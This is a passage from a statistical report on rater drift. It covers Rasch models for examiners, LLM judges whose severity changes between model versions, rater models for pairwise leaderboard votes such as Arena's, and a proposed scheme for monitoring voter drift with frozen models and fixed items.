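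- u_jm, the rater-by-period term, which is how much rater j's change differs from that average

A period can be an hour, a day or a whole year's examination. Both new terms are zero in the first period, and in each later period the values of u average zero across the raters.

Suppose three raters have severities of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 in the first week. In the second week, the first two become stricter by 0.2 and the third by 0.8. The average change, p, is 0.4, so u is −0.2 for the first two raters and 0.4 for the third.

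If the raters mark some of the same answers each week, the analyst can estimate u. On shared answers, the gap in severity between the first and third raters grows from 1.0 to 1.6, but other changes would produce exactly the same gaps.

| What happened | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Average change (p) | Rater 3's difference from it (u) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All became stricter | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.8 | +0.4 | +0.4 |
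| Only rater 3 became stricter | 0 | 0 | +0.6 | +0.2 | +0.4 |
| Raters 1 and 2 became more lenient | −0.6 | −0.6 | 0 | −0.4 | +0.4 |

In the last row, only rater 3 has kept to the original standard, but overlap between the raters makes rater 3 look like the one who drifted. If a manager retrained rater 3 to match the others, none of the raters would still apply the original standard.

Estimating p is harder because raters usually mark new answers in each period. Adding 0.4 to both p and the quality of every answer from that period leaves all the predicted ratings unchanged. More double scoring doesn't help, because both raters in a pair mark the same answers in the same period.

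Marking old answers again helps because their quality doesn't change. If the average of quality minus severity falls from 1.0 in January to 0.6 in June, marking the January essays again in June can show how much of the fall comes from raters becoming more severe.

| Explanation | January answers, marked in January | June answers, marked in June | January answers, marked again in June |
|---|---|---|---|
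| Answers became worse by 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Raters became stricter by 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Only the last column separates the two explanations. If the January answers are rated 0.8 in June, changes in the raters account for half of the fall and changes in the answers for the other half. Within a single marking session, a set of essays with agreed marks can likewise separate changes in the raters from changes in the essays.

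*Measuring Change over Time with a Rasch Rating Scale Model* (1997) addresses a similar problem in questionnaires, where responses can change because people have changed or because they now understand the questions differently. It uses anchors to place responses from both times in a common frame of reference. Chen and colleagues also used anchors to correct Arena's rejection rates, but theirs were weaker because the models were frozen and the questions were not.

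*The Effect of Year-to-Year Rater Variation on IRT Linking* describes an analysis that put two years of writing and reading results from American state tests on one scale. The analysts had raters mark the first year's tests again to adjust for differences in rater severity between the years. Without that step, stricter raters in the second year would have made that year's pupils look weaker.

Estimating the rater-by-period terms also takes a lot of data. If the ratings on the German test described earlier had been spread evenly over eight days, with a separate severity for each rater on each day, the standard errors of the severities would have been √8 times as large, or about 0.4 to 0.8 logits. Changes of half a logit would often have gone unnoticed.

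One remedy is to assume that a rater's severity today is probably close to yesterday's, so that each day's estimate also draws on data from nearby days. This makes the estimates more precise if raters change gradually, but it can blur a sudden change, such as one that occurs after a rater is retrained.

### What studies of examination raters found

In *The Stability of Rater Characteristics in Large Scale Assessment Programs*, Congdon and McQueen (1997) examined changes in raters' severity and fit over only eight days of a large assessment. Later researchers cite their 2000 article on the same subject as evidence that a rater's severity drifts.

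Such drift makes a single correction for each rater unfair. If a rater's severity rises steadily from 0 to 1 logit during the marking, the model's estimate will be about 0.5. The correction then gives the first candidates nearly half a logit too much and the last candidates nearly half a logit too little.

Hoskens and Wilson (2001), in *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items*, estimated how severely raters marked an essay for the Golden State Examination in California in five successive periods. During the marking, they sent feedback to the table leaders, who interpreted it and passed it on to their raters. Both harsh and mild raters drifted towards the mean severity.

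The convergence can't be confidently attributed to the feedback, because the planned comparison with a control condition failed. Hoskens and Wilson believed it failed because of contamination at the level of the table leaders. Raters who sit together and talk may also converge without any feedback. Convergence makes marking fairer between candidates in the same session, but it doesn't show that the panel's average stayed the same.

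Raters can drift in more than severity. Wolfe, Moulder and Myford (2001), in *Detecting differential rater functioning over time (DRIFT)*, defined drift as any interaction between rater and time, and tested Rasch methods on simulated ratings with several kinds of drift built in. The methods detected two kinds reasonably well when the effects were at least moderate in size: primacy and recency, and changes in how much a rater avoids or favours the ends of the scale.

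The methods were much worse at detecting practice and fatigue effects, in which a rater becomes more or less accurate over time. They found more than half of the affected raters only when the effect was very large. This is probably because a rater who becomes stricter gives lower marks throughout, which shifts the average, while a tired rater errs in both directions and the errors partly cancel. False alarms were about as common as they should have been for every kind of drift, so an alarm is more informative than the absence of one.

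Another problem is that real examinations often give each essay only one rating. This was the case for the Advanced Placement (AP) examination in English literature, which American high-school students take for university credit. Wolfe, Myford and colleagues (2007), in *Monitoring Reader Performance and DRIFT*, had a panel of very experienced raters choose benchmark essays and agree on a mark for each. The researchers gave raters copies of these essays during the marking and recorded when each rater began and finished every packet. The benchmarks connected raters who otherwise had no essays in common, and the times let the researchers follow each rater through the session.

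Myford and Wolfe (2009), in *Monitoring Rater Performance Over Time*, applied the many-facet approach to ratings from the 2002 examination in the same subject. Some raters' accuracy changed significantly during the marking, while others changed how they used the scale's categories. A programme that tracked only average severity could miss both. A rater who starts to give 4s and 5s in place of 2s and 8s may keep the same average, but the best candidates will lose marks and the weakest will gain them.

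*Formulation of Grade Response Multilevel DRIFT Model* points out that these models show how each rater changes but not why. *Rater effects on essay scoring* (Leckie and Baird, 2011) used a multilevel analysis to study severity drift and central tendency together with the raters' experience. A multilevel model treats raters as members of a larger population and pulls each rater's estimate towards the population average, especially when the rater has given few ratings. Analysts are therefore less likely to mistake noise for drift.

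Raters also change from one examination to the next. *The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* (2020) followed a large group of raters who marked the writing paper of a national English examination between 2002 and 2014. Individual raters' severity and consistency in one year were a poor guide to the next, so a testing program can't measure its raters once and reuse the corrections every year.

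The effect on candidates can still be small. Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* reports that essay raters became slightly stricter on some traits and moderately more lenient on others. The total effect was less than one point on tests whose scores spanned 432 to 582 points. The company scores tests commercially, so it has an interest in reassuring results. The opposite changes would also partly cancel in a total score, so a test that reported each trait separately might show more drift.

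### An AI interviewer and a change of reviewers

The same methods can show whether an AI system has improved. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied Zara, an AI agent that interviews job applicants by video for the recruitment company micro1. Between March and August 2026, the company's reviewers watched 2,611 recorded interviews in 14 batches, about one every two weeks. They scored nine aspects of each interview, such as the structure of the conversation, the length of pauses and whether the video froze. Zhang and Esposito averaged the nine scores into an index, measured in standard deviations.

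Reviewer A worked on every batch and was alone at first. Reviewer B joined on 21 May and scored roughly half of each batch from then on. A third reviewer scored 47 recordings in a single batch. A and B scored different recordings, so their averages are comparable only if the company gave both a similar mix of interviews. If it did, a gap between their averages in the same batch reflects the reviewers, not the agent.

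B's scores were 0.79 standard deviations lower than A's. The batch a recording came from explained only 1.4 percent of the variation in the index, and adding the reviewer raised this to 16.2 percent, so the reviewer predicted an interview's score much better than the date did.

Zhang and Esposito used a simple additive model instead of the Rasch formula:

score = state of the agent in that batch + effect of the reviewer + noise

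Setting A's effect to zero makes B's effect −0.79. When both reviewers score a batch, its average is the agent's state on A's scale minus 0.79 times the share of recordings that B scored. A scored every recording on 9 May, but B scored 112 of the 260 recordings (43 percent) on 10 August.

| Part of the change from 9 May to 10 August | Standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Improvement on reviewer A's scale | +0.48 |
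| Effect of B's arrival (43% × −0.79) | −0.34 |
| **Change in the raw average** | **+0.13** |

(The parts add up to 0.14 because of rounding.) B's arrival hid about 70 percent of the improvement. If B had been as lenient as B was strict, the raw average would have risen by 0.82 instead, and the company would have greatly overestimated its agent's improvement.

Over the whole period, the raw index rose by 0.002 standard deviations a month, indistinguishable from no change. Adjusted for the reviewers, it rose by 0.102 a month (standard error 0.021). The smoothed adjusted index rose by 0.53 standard deviations from late March to 10 August.

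Ordinary changes in workload also shift the raw average. B's share of the recordings fell from 56 percent in the batch of 27 July to 43 percent in the next one. That alone would raise the raw average by 0.10, as much as the estimated improvement in a typical month.

A single correction for each reviewer isn't enough if the company wants to know which aspects to fix. B's scores were 1.40 standard deviations lower than A's on pauses but only 0.13 lower on the structure of the conversation. The reviewers largely agreed about events, such as a frozen video, and disagreed about matters of degree, such as how long a pause is too long. B was stricter than A on the index but, within the same batches, was 2.2 percentage points less likely to report a critical failure.

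Zhang and Esposito could test for individual drift. Across the nine batches A and B shared, the gap between them ranged from 0.53 to 0.90 standard deviations, which is more variation than chance would normally produce, but it showed no trend. Taken alone, A's scores rose by 0.124 standard deviations a month, so the improvement doesn't depend on the correction for B.

The method assumes that the raters had no shared drift, which could not be tested. If raters A and B both became more lenient by the same amount, their scores would rise together and the gap between them would stay the same, just as if the agent had improved.

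The timing gives some reason to suspect that the reviewers became more lenient. The largest step in the adjusted index, 0.34 standard deviations, came between the batches of 21 May and 1 June, just after B had joined and seven weeks after the latest logged software release. If A alone had become more lenient by that much, the gap between the reviewers should have widened from 0.66 to about 1.0. It was 0.53 in the next batch, so a change in A alone is unlikely. The data would fit two new colleagues comparing notes and settling on an easier standard, but they would also fit a real improvement.

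Other evidence favours a real improvement. The share of interviews with a fault in the conversation's structure fell from 63 to 23 percent, and the aspects that improved were mostly ones the engineers had worked on. Speech pacing, where the reviewers' standards differed, did not improve. If the reviewers had become more lenient in general, its ratings should have risen too, unless they had little room to rise. Support tickets about interviews also fell by about 10 percent a month relative to tickets about technical issues. Applicants submit these tickets, so a change in the reviewers' standards can't have affected them. However, the number of interview tickets did not fall in absolute terms, and Zhang and Esposito treat the tickets as evidence only of the direction of change.

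The company could have tested the assumption directly by having A score old recordings again. It paid its reviewers about $7,800 a month, or roughly $13 a recording, counting recordings from test versions of the agent. Rescoring 100 of the spring recordings in August would have cost about $1,300. Even if A's two scores for the same recording were unrelated, the average difference would have a standard error of about 0.13, small enough to detect a shared drift of 0.5.

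The applicants also changed, and rescoring would not solve that problem. Software and engineering jobs grew from 17 percent of interviews in March to 27 percent in May. Among people who applied to jobs advertised in April, 79 percent came through referrals, compared with 44 percent for August. If the newer applicants had better internet connections or found the agent easier to talk to, the scores would have risen even with the same agent and the same standards. The company could reweight the scores to hold the mix of jobs and applicants constant, but the scored recordings aren't labeled with either.

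The agent's score also moved when the company had released nothing. Zhang and Esposito estimate that after about five weeks without new scores, the uncertainty about the index would be as large as the change around the biggest release, 0.20 standard deviations. The estimate is rough, with a plausible range of 1 to 21 weeks, because it rests on only 14 batches. Most of the movement came in a few steps, so the uncertainty would not grow as smoothly as the calculation assumes. Zhang and Esposito recommend giving part of every batch to two raters and keeping at least one rater the same across all batches. This would protect the company from a change of raters, but the company would still need old recordings to detect a change that the raters share.

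### Drift when language models do the rating

Language models don't get tired or compare notes. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), a study with hypotheses registered in advance, tested whether replacing human raters with models removes drift. Twelve models marked 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school examination, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Each model marked every essay three times, so differences between the models' averages directly measure differences in severity.

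The averages spanned 219 points, although all the models' marks correlated similarly with human marks, between 0.47 and 0.56. Severity changed significantly between the older and newer versions in all five pairs of models.

| Change of version | Change in average mark | Agreement with human marks (weighted kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | 0.32 to 0.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | 0.36 to 0.25 |
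| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | 0.36 to 0.35 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | 0.18 to 0.33 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | 0.38 to 0.38 |

Newer versions were not consistently stricter or more lenient, even within the Sonnet family. If a school had switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between terms, its marks would have fallen by 133 points even if its pupils wrote as well as they had the term before.

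Agreement with human marks changed measurably in four of the five pairs, although Sunkavalli had predicted that it would stay the same while severity changed. Agreement is still a poor way to detect changes in severity. It didn't clearly change between the Llama versions, even though their marks differed by 71 points, and a school can't tell from a drop in agreement whether the new marks are too high or too low.

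Trend scoring works better. Having both versions mark the same 20 essays would detect each of the four larger changes at least 86 percent of the time. Detecting the smallest change, 19 points, takes about 100 essays because the difference between two versions varies from essay to essay, with a standard deviation of 47 to 104 points depending on the pair. Even at the lower figure, the average difference over 20 essays has a standard error of 10.5 points, so a change of 19 points could be chance. With 100 essays, the standard error falls to 4.7 points.

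The same kind of anchor can correct the marks. In a simulated switch from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, using 100 essays with human marks to adjust each version's marks reduced the false decline from 133 points to almost zero on average, with a typical error of about 7 points in any one case. The correction was much less effective for single essays, because the models also disagreed with people about which essays were better. Across the models, it reduced the typical error for a single essay from 191 to 160 points.

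The anchors need to match the task. When models gave one overall mark for an essay instead of five marks for separate criteria, some became much stricter and others more lenient. Rewording the instructions hardly changed how the models ranked by severity in Portuguese but changed it considerably in English. Editing the instructions can therefore have the same effect as replacing the rater, even if the model is the same.

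During the study, the hosting service cut off access to Sonnet 4 after the model had marked the Portuguese essays but before it could mark the English ones. An operator who loses access to an old version may never be able to compare its scores with its replacement's unless they have already saved the old version's marks on a set of anchor essays.

Sunkavalli used a single hosting service, so the changes may come partly from how that service ran the models. They are also differences between versions, not drift within one version. For every version in the table except Sonnet 4, repeated checks on 12 essays found no change during the study. Sonnet 4 completed only one check before it was cut off, so its stability is unknown. If a model stays fixed, drift should come in steps when the version, hosting or instructions change, and an operator who logs those dates knows when to mark the anchors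 again. But providers can update a model without changing its name, so regular checks are necessary even when the log shows no change.

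## Fitting rater models to pairwise votes

The many-facet Rasch model is fitted to marks and is mainly used to estimate how severe each rater is. A vote between two answers reveals less about severity, because a strict voter is equally strict with both answers and the effect cancels out when they pick a winner. A rater model for a site like Arena therefore has to estimate how readily a voter rejects both answers, how reliably they pick the stronger model, and whether voters in some groups or periods favour particular models.

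### One model for all four buttons

Suppose voter v compares models A and B in period m. The gap between the models, as this voter sees it, is:

D = κ_v × [(θ_A + δ_A) − (θ_B + δ_B)]

Here θ is a model's strength, as before, and δ adjusts it for the voter's group and the period. For example, a model that German speakers like more than other voters do has a positive δ among German speakers. The voter's sharpness is κ_v. A voter with a sharpness of 0 picks at random, and the sharper a voter is, the more often they vote for the stronger model.

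Each button has a weight, and its probability is that weight divided by the sum of all four.

| Vote | Weight |
|---|---|
| A is better | e^(D/2) |
| B is better | e^(−D/2) |
| Tie | ν |
| Both are bad | e^(r_v + p_m − b_AB) |

ν is the readiness to call a tie, r_v is the voter's own readiness to reject both answers, and p_m is how much readier all voters have become to do so by period m. b_AB describes how acceptable the answers from this pair of models usually are. The first three weights follow Davidson's 1970 extension of the Bradley–Terry model, which Bakshi and colleagues applied to Arena's votes. The fourth does the same job as the separate baseline for each pair in Chen and colleagues' regression.

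Dividing the first weight by the second gives odds of e^D for A over B, so the rejection terms do not affect decisive votes. The table starts from a pair whose votes resemble Arena's averages and changes one term at a time.

| Change | A wins | B wins | Tie | Both bad | A's share of decisive votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.7% | 21.3% | 19.0% | 17.0% | 66.7% |
| Threshold for rejection falls, so r or p rises by 0.5 | 38.4% | 19.2% | 17.1% | 25.2% | 66.7% |
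| Sharpness rises from 1 to 1.5 | 48.5% | 17.1% | 18.2% | 16.2% | 73.9% |
| A's δ falls by 0.3 (52 rating points) | 37.7% | 25.4% | 19.5% | 17.4% | 59.7% |

With only one pair of models, an analyst couldn't tell the last two kinds of change apart, because A's share would also rise to 73.9 percent if voters came to like A more by 0.35 logits. With many pairs, the analyst could distinguish them, because greater sharpness widens every gap in proportion, while a change in A's δ affects only A's battles.

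| Term | Votes needed to estimate it |
|---|---|
| Strength θ | Decisive votes that link all the models |
| Sharpness κ | One voter's decisive votes on several pairs with clear gaps in strength |
| Adjustment δ | Decisive votes on the same models from different groups or periods |
| Voter's readiness to reject r | Votes by different voters on the same pairs |
| Shared change p | Votes on the same frozen pairs in different periods |

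Some terms also need a fixed zero or unit. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) proves this for language models that act as judges, each with its own sharpness. Votes determine the scores only up to a shift and the sharpness values only up to a common scale. For example, doubling every judge's sharpness and halving every gap between models leaves the predictions unchanged. If all the models were equally good, the votes would contain no information about sharpness.

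Sharpness also depends on the pair. Votes between versions of the same model split as if the gap between them were 1.37 times as large, so a voter who happened to get many such pairs would look sharper than they are. Voters' readiness to tie also varies with the pair and the question. Bakshi and colleagues found that 44 percent of votes between versions of one model picked no winner, compared with 35 percent between unrelated models. Tang found that draws were more common on very easy questions and on highly objective ones, with risk ratios of 1.37 and 1.35. An analyst who ignored these differences could mistake a voter who asks easy questions for an indecisive one.

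### am-ELO and the ability of annotators

Researchers have estimated the sharpness term from real Arena votes. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *am-ELO*, call it the annotator's ability and add it to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−κ_v(θ_A − θ_B))

For a pair 100 points apart, a voter with an ability of 1 picks the stronger model 64 percent of the time, and a voter with an ability of 2 picks it 76 percent of the time. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) describes an earlier method, CrowdBT, which also gives each annotator a reliability. The two-parameter model used in testing has the same multiplier, which describes how well a question separates strong candidates from weak ones. The Rasch model keeps this multiplier fixed, so am-ELO belongs to a related but different family of models.

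An annotator with a negative ability tends to prefer the model that ranks lower overall. With an ability of −1, the voter in the example would pick the stronger model only 36 percent of the time. Allowing negative values also creates a problem, because reversing the sign of every ability and every score leaves the predictions unchanged. When Liu and colleagues ran the method from five random starting points without correcting for this, two runs apparently produced one ranking and three produced its exact reverse. They solved the problem by requiring the abilities to add up to 1, which assumes that most annotators vote sensibly.

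Their data came from Arena's first months, April to June 2023, and contained 33,000 votes from 13,000 internet addresses. They kept only annotators with at least 50 votes, which left 42 annotators (0.3 percent of the addresses), 4,321 votes (13 percent of the total) and 20 models.

Vote predictions improved only slightly. The mean squared error fell from 0.1234 with an ordinary fit to 0.1208, with a reported spread of about 0.003. The AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction, rose from 0.750 to 0.758, with a spread of about 0.007. Liu and colleagues call the improvement significant, but it is about the size of the spread.

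The results were more impressive when they corrupted the votes of up to half the annotators. In three of the four kinds of corruption, am-ELO reduced inconsistency in the ranking to about 30 percent of what the ordinary methods gave. It also identified the corrupted annotators with up to 95 percent accuracy. But the test was easier than it sounds, because in the condition called "random", a win for A always became a tie or a win for B, which made these votes closer to reversed than to random. A voter who really chose at random would have an ability near zero and would be harder to tell from a weak but honest one.

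On a public site, low ability could simply reflect a minority preference. In the earlier example, students preferred B to A while programmers preferred A to B. If programmers were the majority, the students would get a negative ability on that pair, even though they know what they like. Liu and colleagues propose warning or excluding annotators below a threshold and rewarding the others in proportion to their ability. On questions of taste, that would reward people for agreeing with the majority and make the ranking less sensitive to everyone else's preferences.

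A voter's estimated ability also depends on how willing they are to pick a winner. Am-ELO counts a tie as half a win, so a voter who picks the stronger model in two-thirds of their decisive votes but ties half the time would have roughly half the ability of someone with the same decisive record who never ties. If "both are bad" votes also count as ties, a voter who becomes stricter will seem to have become less discerning. The combined model avoids this by giving ties and "both are bad" votes their own weights. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a single number captures only an annotator's discrimination and agreement with others.

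### Letting scores move over time

Am-ELO has no term for the date. Time-varying Bradley–Terry models have one, but they put it on the competitors, because most of them come from sport, where teams get better and worse. Bong, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Nonparametric Estimation in the Dynamic Bradley-Terry Model*, write the log-odds that i beats j at time t as:

log-odds(i beats j at time t) = β_i(t) − β_j(t)

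Each competitor has a curve β(t) instead of a single strength, and the curves add up to zero at every moment. To estimate strengths on 1 June, the method weights each result by how close it is to that date and then fits an ordinary Bradley–Terry model. A competitor with no games in June can therefore still be rated using its results from May and July. A unique solution requires only that the weighted results connect every competitor to every other through chains of wins.

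This flexibility requires more data. In Bong and colleagues' error bound for evenly scheduled games, halving the error takes about eight times as many games, compared with four times for fixed strengths. A wide weighting window also makes a sudden change look gradual, so if a site redesigned its page on 27 May, the estimated scores might start to move in April.

Elo ratings follow changes more crudely. *Pairwise Comparisons with Flexible Time-Dynamics* (2019) points out that they track competitors over time as a by-product of updating after each game. They use only past results, but *A State-Space Perspective on Modelling and Inference for Online Skill Rating* (2023) recommends using later results as well when looking back. Doing so made its estimates for the football club Tottenham from 2011 to 2023 less jumpy and more realistic. An analyst studying how Arena's voters changed is also looking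 back, so they should use votes from both before and after each date.

If a football team's curve falls, the team has probably got worse. A frozen model doesn't change, so if its curve falls relative to other frozen models, the voters, their questions or the site must have changed. The δ terms in the combined model measure this movement.

The choice of zero point can make frozen models seem to get worse when a new model arrives. Suppose three frozen models have scores of 50, 0 and −50, and a new model is 200 points better than the middle one. If the four scores must add up to zero, the frozen models drop to 0, −50 and −100. Each seems to have got worse by 50 points, though voters haven't changed their minds about any of them. Setting the average of the frozen models to zero in every period removes this false decline. It also means frozen models can move only relative to each other. For example,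 if voters tire of long answers, the wordy models fall while the terse ones rise.

Frozen models also provide a fixed scale for measuring voters' sharpness. If the gaps among these models all shrink by the same proportion, voters have become less sharp on average. The fall in the stronger model's typical lead on Arena during 2023 would correspond to a drop in sharpness of about a quarter. A change in taste that hurt the stronger models would also shrink the average gap, so an analyst should check whether the gaps shrank for most pairs.

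### Few votes per voter

A rater model for Arena needs enough votes from each voter. The log to August 2024 contains 1,795,852 battles from 491,867 identifiers, or about 3.7 each, of which roughly 2.3 would be decisive. On pairs where the stronger model wins two-thirds of decisive votes, the standard error of a voter's sharpness is approximately:

standard error = 1 / √(0.107 × number of decisive votes)

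For the average identifier, the standard error of the estimated sharpness is about 2.0. Since the average sharpness is 1, such an estimate can't distinguish an excellent judge from someone who votes backwards. With 100 votes, about as many as the typical annotator in the am-ELO study cast, the standard error would still be about 0.4. Reducing it to 0.1 takes almost 1,500 votes.

A voter's readiness to reject a pair is also hard to estimate. Someone who rejects 17 percent of pairs has a 47 percent chance of never pressing "both are bad" in four votes. If they never press it, a model that estimated their leniency separately would put it at infinity.

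Outside researchers often lack the data to fit rater models. Moondra and colleagues note that their Arena data don't identify voters, although one person may have voted many times. Arena releases only part of the data it collects.

### Voters who write their own questions

The second problem is that voters write their own questions, and more votes per person would not solve it. Suppose one voter asks about tax law and rejects 30 percent of pairs, while another asks for recipes and rejects 10 percent. The first voter may be stricter, or tax law may be harder for the models. Two examiners can be compared by having them mark some of the same essays, but on Arena nobody else judges the answers to the first voter's tax questions.

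Shared models are a weaker link between voters. If two voters judge the same pair of models, the analyst can compare how often they reject both models, but a difference could come from the voters, their questions, or both. For a leaderboard, the comparison can still show whether the conditions that models face have changed, but not whether people's standards have changed, which matters to anyone deciding whether to correct for the difference.

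### Groups, random effects and shared questions

Pooling voters into groups, such as speakers of one language or newcomers and regulars, would let a site estimate one sharpness and one set of model adjustments per group from thousands of votes instead of four. The groups can't be too small, however. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) uses votes from the HUMAINE leaderboard, which covers 33 models, but analyzes only 15 of them to keep the models well connected within each group. Even then, one ethnic group had 1,392 votes, an average of about 13 for each of the 105 pairs. Pooling also doesn't separate the effects of voters from those of their questions if the groups ask about different things.

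Another approach uses random effects, which pull estimates based on few votes towards the average, as in the multilevel analysis of examination raters. For example, if voters' true readiness to reject has a spread of 0.8 logits, the estimate for a voter with 3.7 votes gives one quarter of the weight to that voter's own record and three quarters to the average. With 100 votes, the voter's own record gets 90 percent of the weight.

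The estimates for individual voters remain poor, but a leaderboard mainly needs the average for each month, which is based on thousands of voters. The simplest version of the model assumes that a voter's strictness is unrelated to when they arrived. This is false for Arena, where newcomers became stricter over time, so the model should include each voter's month of arrival.

*Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) describes a Bradley–Terry model of this general kind that estimates each rater's quality. But Fang and colleagues say in their survey that the statistical foundations for models that allow for differences between judges remain largely open. There is also evidence for keeping such models small. In *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models*, Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues (2026) estimated the abilities of crowd workers and the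 difficulty of their tasks on six data sets without using the correct answers. On most of the data sets, these estimates closely matched those made with the answers, but they became less reliable as the number of traits grew. Arena is a harder case, because most of its questions have no correct answer and only one person judges each pair of answers.

Shared questions are the only one of these remedies that separates differences between voters from differences in what they ask. If many people judge the same saved pairs of answers, differences between their verdicts can't come from the question or the models. Chen and colleagues suggest these fixed pairs as a stricter anchor than frozen models. The data on each voter remain sparse, so fixed pairs work best together with groups or random effects.

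### What public leaderboards fit now

No public leaderboard appears to have fitted its preference votes with a full many-facet model that includes terms for individual voters and time periods. The usage example for LMArena's ranking software loads only three columns: the first model, the second model and the winner. LMArena also adjusts for style, answer position and model family, but these are features of the comparison rather than the voter.

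HUMAINE comes closest, because Petrova and colleagues adjust each model's strength for the voter's traits. Their formula also pulls estimates for small groups towards the average, initially assuming that a group's taste changes a model's score by roughly 15 points. But it doesn't distinguish between people with the same recorded traits or between votes from different months.

Arena's founders have used related methods for RedTeam Arena, a game in which players try to make a model produce a forbidden phrase. *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* (Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, 2024) describes a joint ranking of the game's models, target phrases and human players. The statistical model has a term for each player, but players are competitors, not judges. The work that applies the many-facet Rasch model itself to AI output (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish; Cong and colleagues)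 uses ratings of summaries, not pairwise votes.

### A monitoring scheme

A site doesn't need a full rater model to find out whether its voters are drifting. It could do so with a small, permanent experiment:

1. Keep about ten frozen models in rotation and have them regularly battle each other. They should differ in strength and style, and have published weights, so that no company can withdraw them. The site should host them itself with the same settings throughout.
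2. Build a bank of about 400 fixed items, each consisting of a question and two saved answers. Draw the questions from past battles, in a set mix of topics and languages, and leave out any whose correct answer will change.
3. Show one item to a random sample of visitors after their own battle, with the two answers in random order. Record who declines, since a change in who takes part could look like drift.
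4. Ask which answer is better, without offering a tie, and then ask whether each answer is acceptable. At present, someone who votes "both are bad" never reveals which answer they preferred.
5. Each month, estimate the win rates and the share of acceptable answers, keeping the mix of items constant. Do this separately for newcomers and returning voters.
6. Set the size of change that triggers an investigation before looking at the results.

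The fixed items and the frozen models together help to locate the cause of a change.

| Verdicts on fixed items | Results of frozen models | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | Steady | No important drift |
| Steady | Changed | Different questions, or a change in how the site runs the models |
| Changed | Changed | Different voters or standards, or a change to the voting page |
| Changed | Steady | Two changes that cancel out, or a problem with the items |

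### How many votes the scheme needs

Suppose the site wants to detect a shift of five percentage points in one win rate, from 50 to 55 percent, between two months. That equals 35 rating points. With the usual test, which gives a false alarm one time in twenty and detects a real shift 80 percent of the time, the number of votes needed in each month is about:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² ≈ 1,570

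A site that monitors many comparisons needs a stricter test. Ten frozen models form 45 pairs, and the usual test would produce about two false alarms a month. Requiring a change of three standard errors reduces this to about one every eight months, but the site then needs 2,950 votes a month for each pair.

Real votes also vary more than the formula assumes. Bakshi and colleagues found that the variance was 1.71 times what their model predicted in Arena's older votes and 1.13 times in newer ones. Using the higher figure as a rough allowance raises the number of decisive votes needed to about 5,050. Collecting that many would take 7,900 votes in ordinary battles, where only about 64 percent of votes are decisive.

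At Arena's recent rate of about 200,000 votes a day, monitoring all 45 pairs with forced choices would take roughly 4 percent of the site's votes. In early 2024, when Arena received one or two thousand votes a day, monitoring a single pair would have taken 8 to 17 percent of them. A small site should pool its pairs and track a few broader quantities, such as how often the stronger model wins or how often wordy models beat terse ones.

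Smaller shifts are much harder to detect. A change of 10 rating points, which could reorder the top of a leaderboard, changes the expected win rate in an even match by only 1.4 percentage points. Detecting it takes twelve times as many votes, or about 61,000 per pair each month.

Even that may not be enough, because votes from the same week tend to shift together, perhaps after a news story or an influx of visitors. In Chen and colleagues' main estimate, allowing for these weekly shocks raised the standard error from 0.07 to 0.18 points a month. Collecting more votes in the same week doesn't remove this noise. If these shocks move win rates by about one percentage point from week to week, the difference between two four-week averages has a standard error of at least 0.7 points. A five-point shift would still be detectable, but reliably detecting a 1.4-point shift would take about 14 weeks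 of votes in each average.

### What monitoring costs

The items in the bank will gradually become known. With 400 items and 5,050 votes a month, each item is judged about 13 times a month, and some visitors will post items online. A leak would do less damage than in an ordinary benchmark, because the answers are already saved and a developer can't improve its model's score by training on leaked items. But a visitor who has read a discussion of an item no longer judges it independently. The site can show each item only once to each identifier and replace a tenth of the bank every few months. The old and new items should run side by side for a while, so that a change of items doesn't look like a change of voters.

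People may also judge other people's questions less carefully than their own. A stranger comparing two long answers about a lease may not know what the person who asked needed. Votes on the fixed items therefore can't replace votes on visitors' own questions in the public ranking. More random clicking on the fixed items would also look like a loss of sharpness. Including a few items in which one answer is plainly wrong would help to detect random clicking.

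Old models create a different problem, because someone who came to try the latest AI may get two weak answers from 2023 and leave. Arena shows its best models more often to avoid this. If 2 percent of battles are between frozen models, the average visitor sees one in every fifty battles. Saved answers are less of a problem, because the visitor's own question still goes to current models.

Old models also become less informative as new ones improve. A battle that the newer model wins 95 percent of the time provides about a fifth as much information about a change in the odds as an evenly matched one. The site therefore has to add stronger frozen models from time to time and link them to the old ones through direct battles. Each link adds error: if replacing the whole panel once adds a standard error of 5 points, replacing it four times adds 10. A site that wants to compare models several years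 apart should therefore keep a few of the original models in rotation, even when hardly anyone wants to use them.
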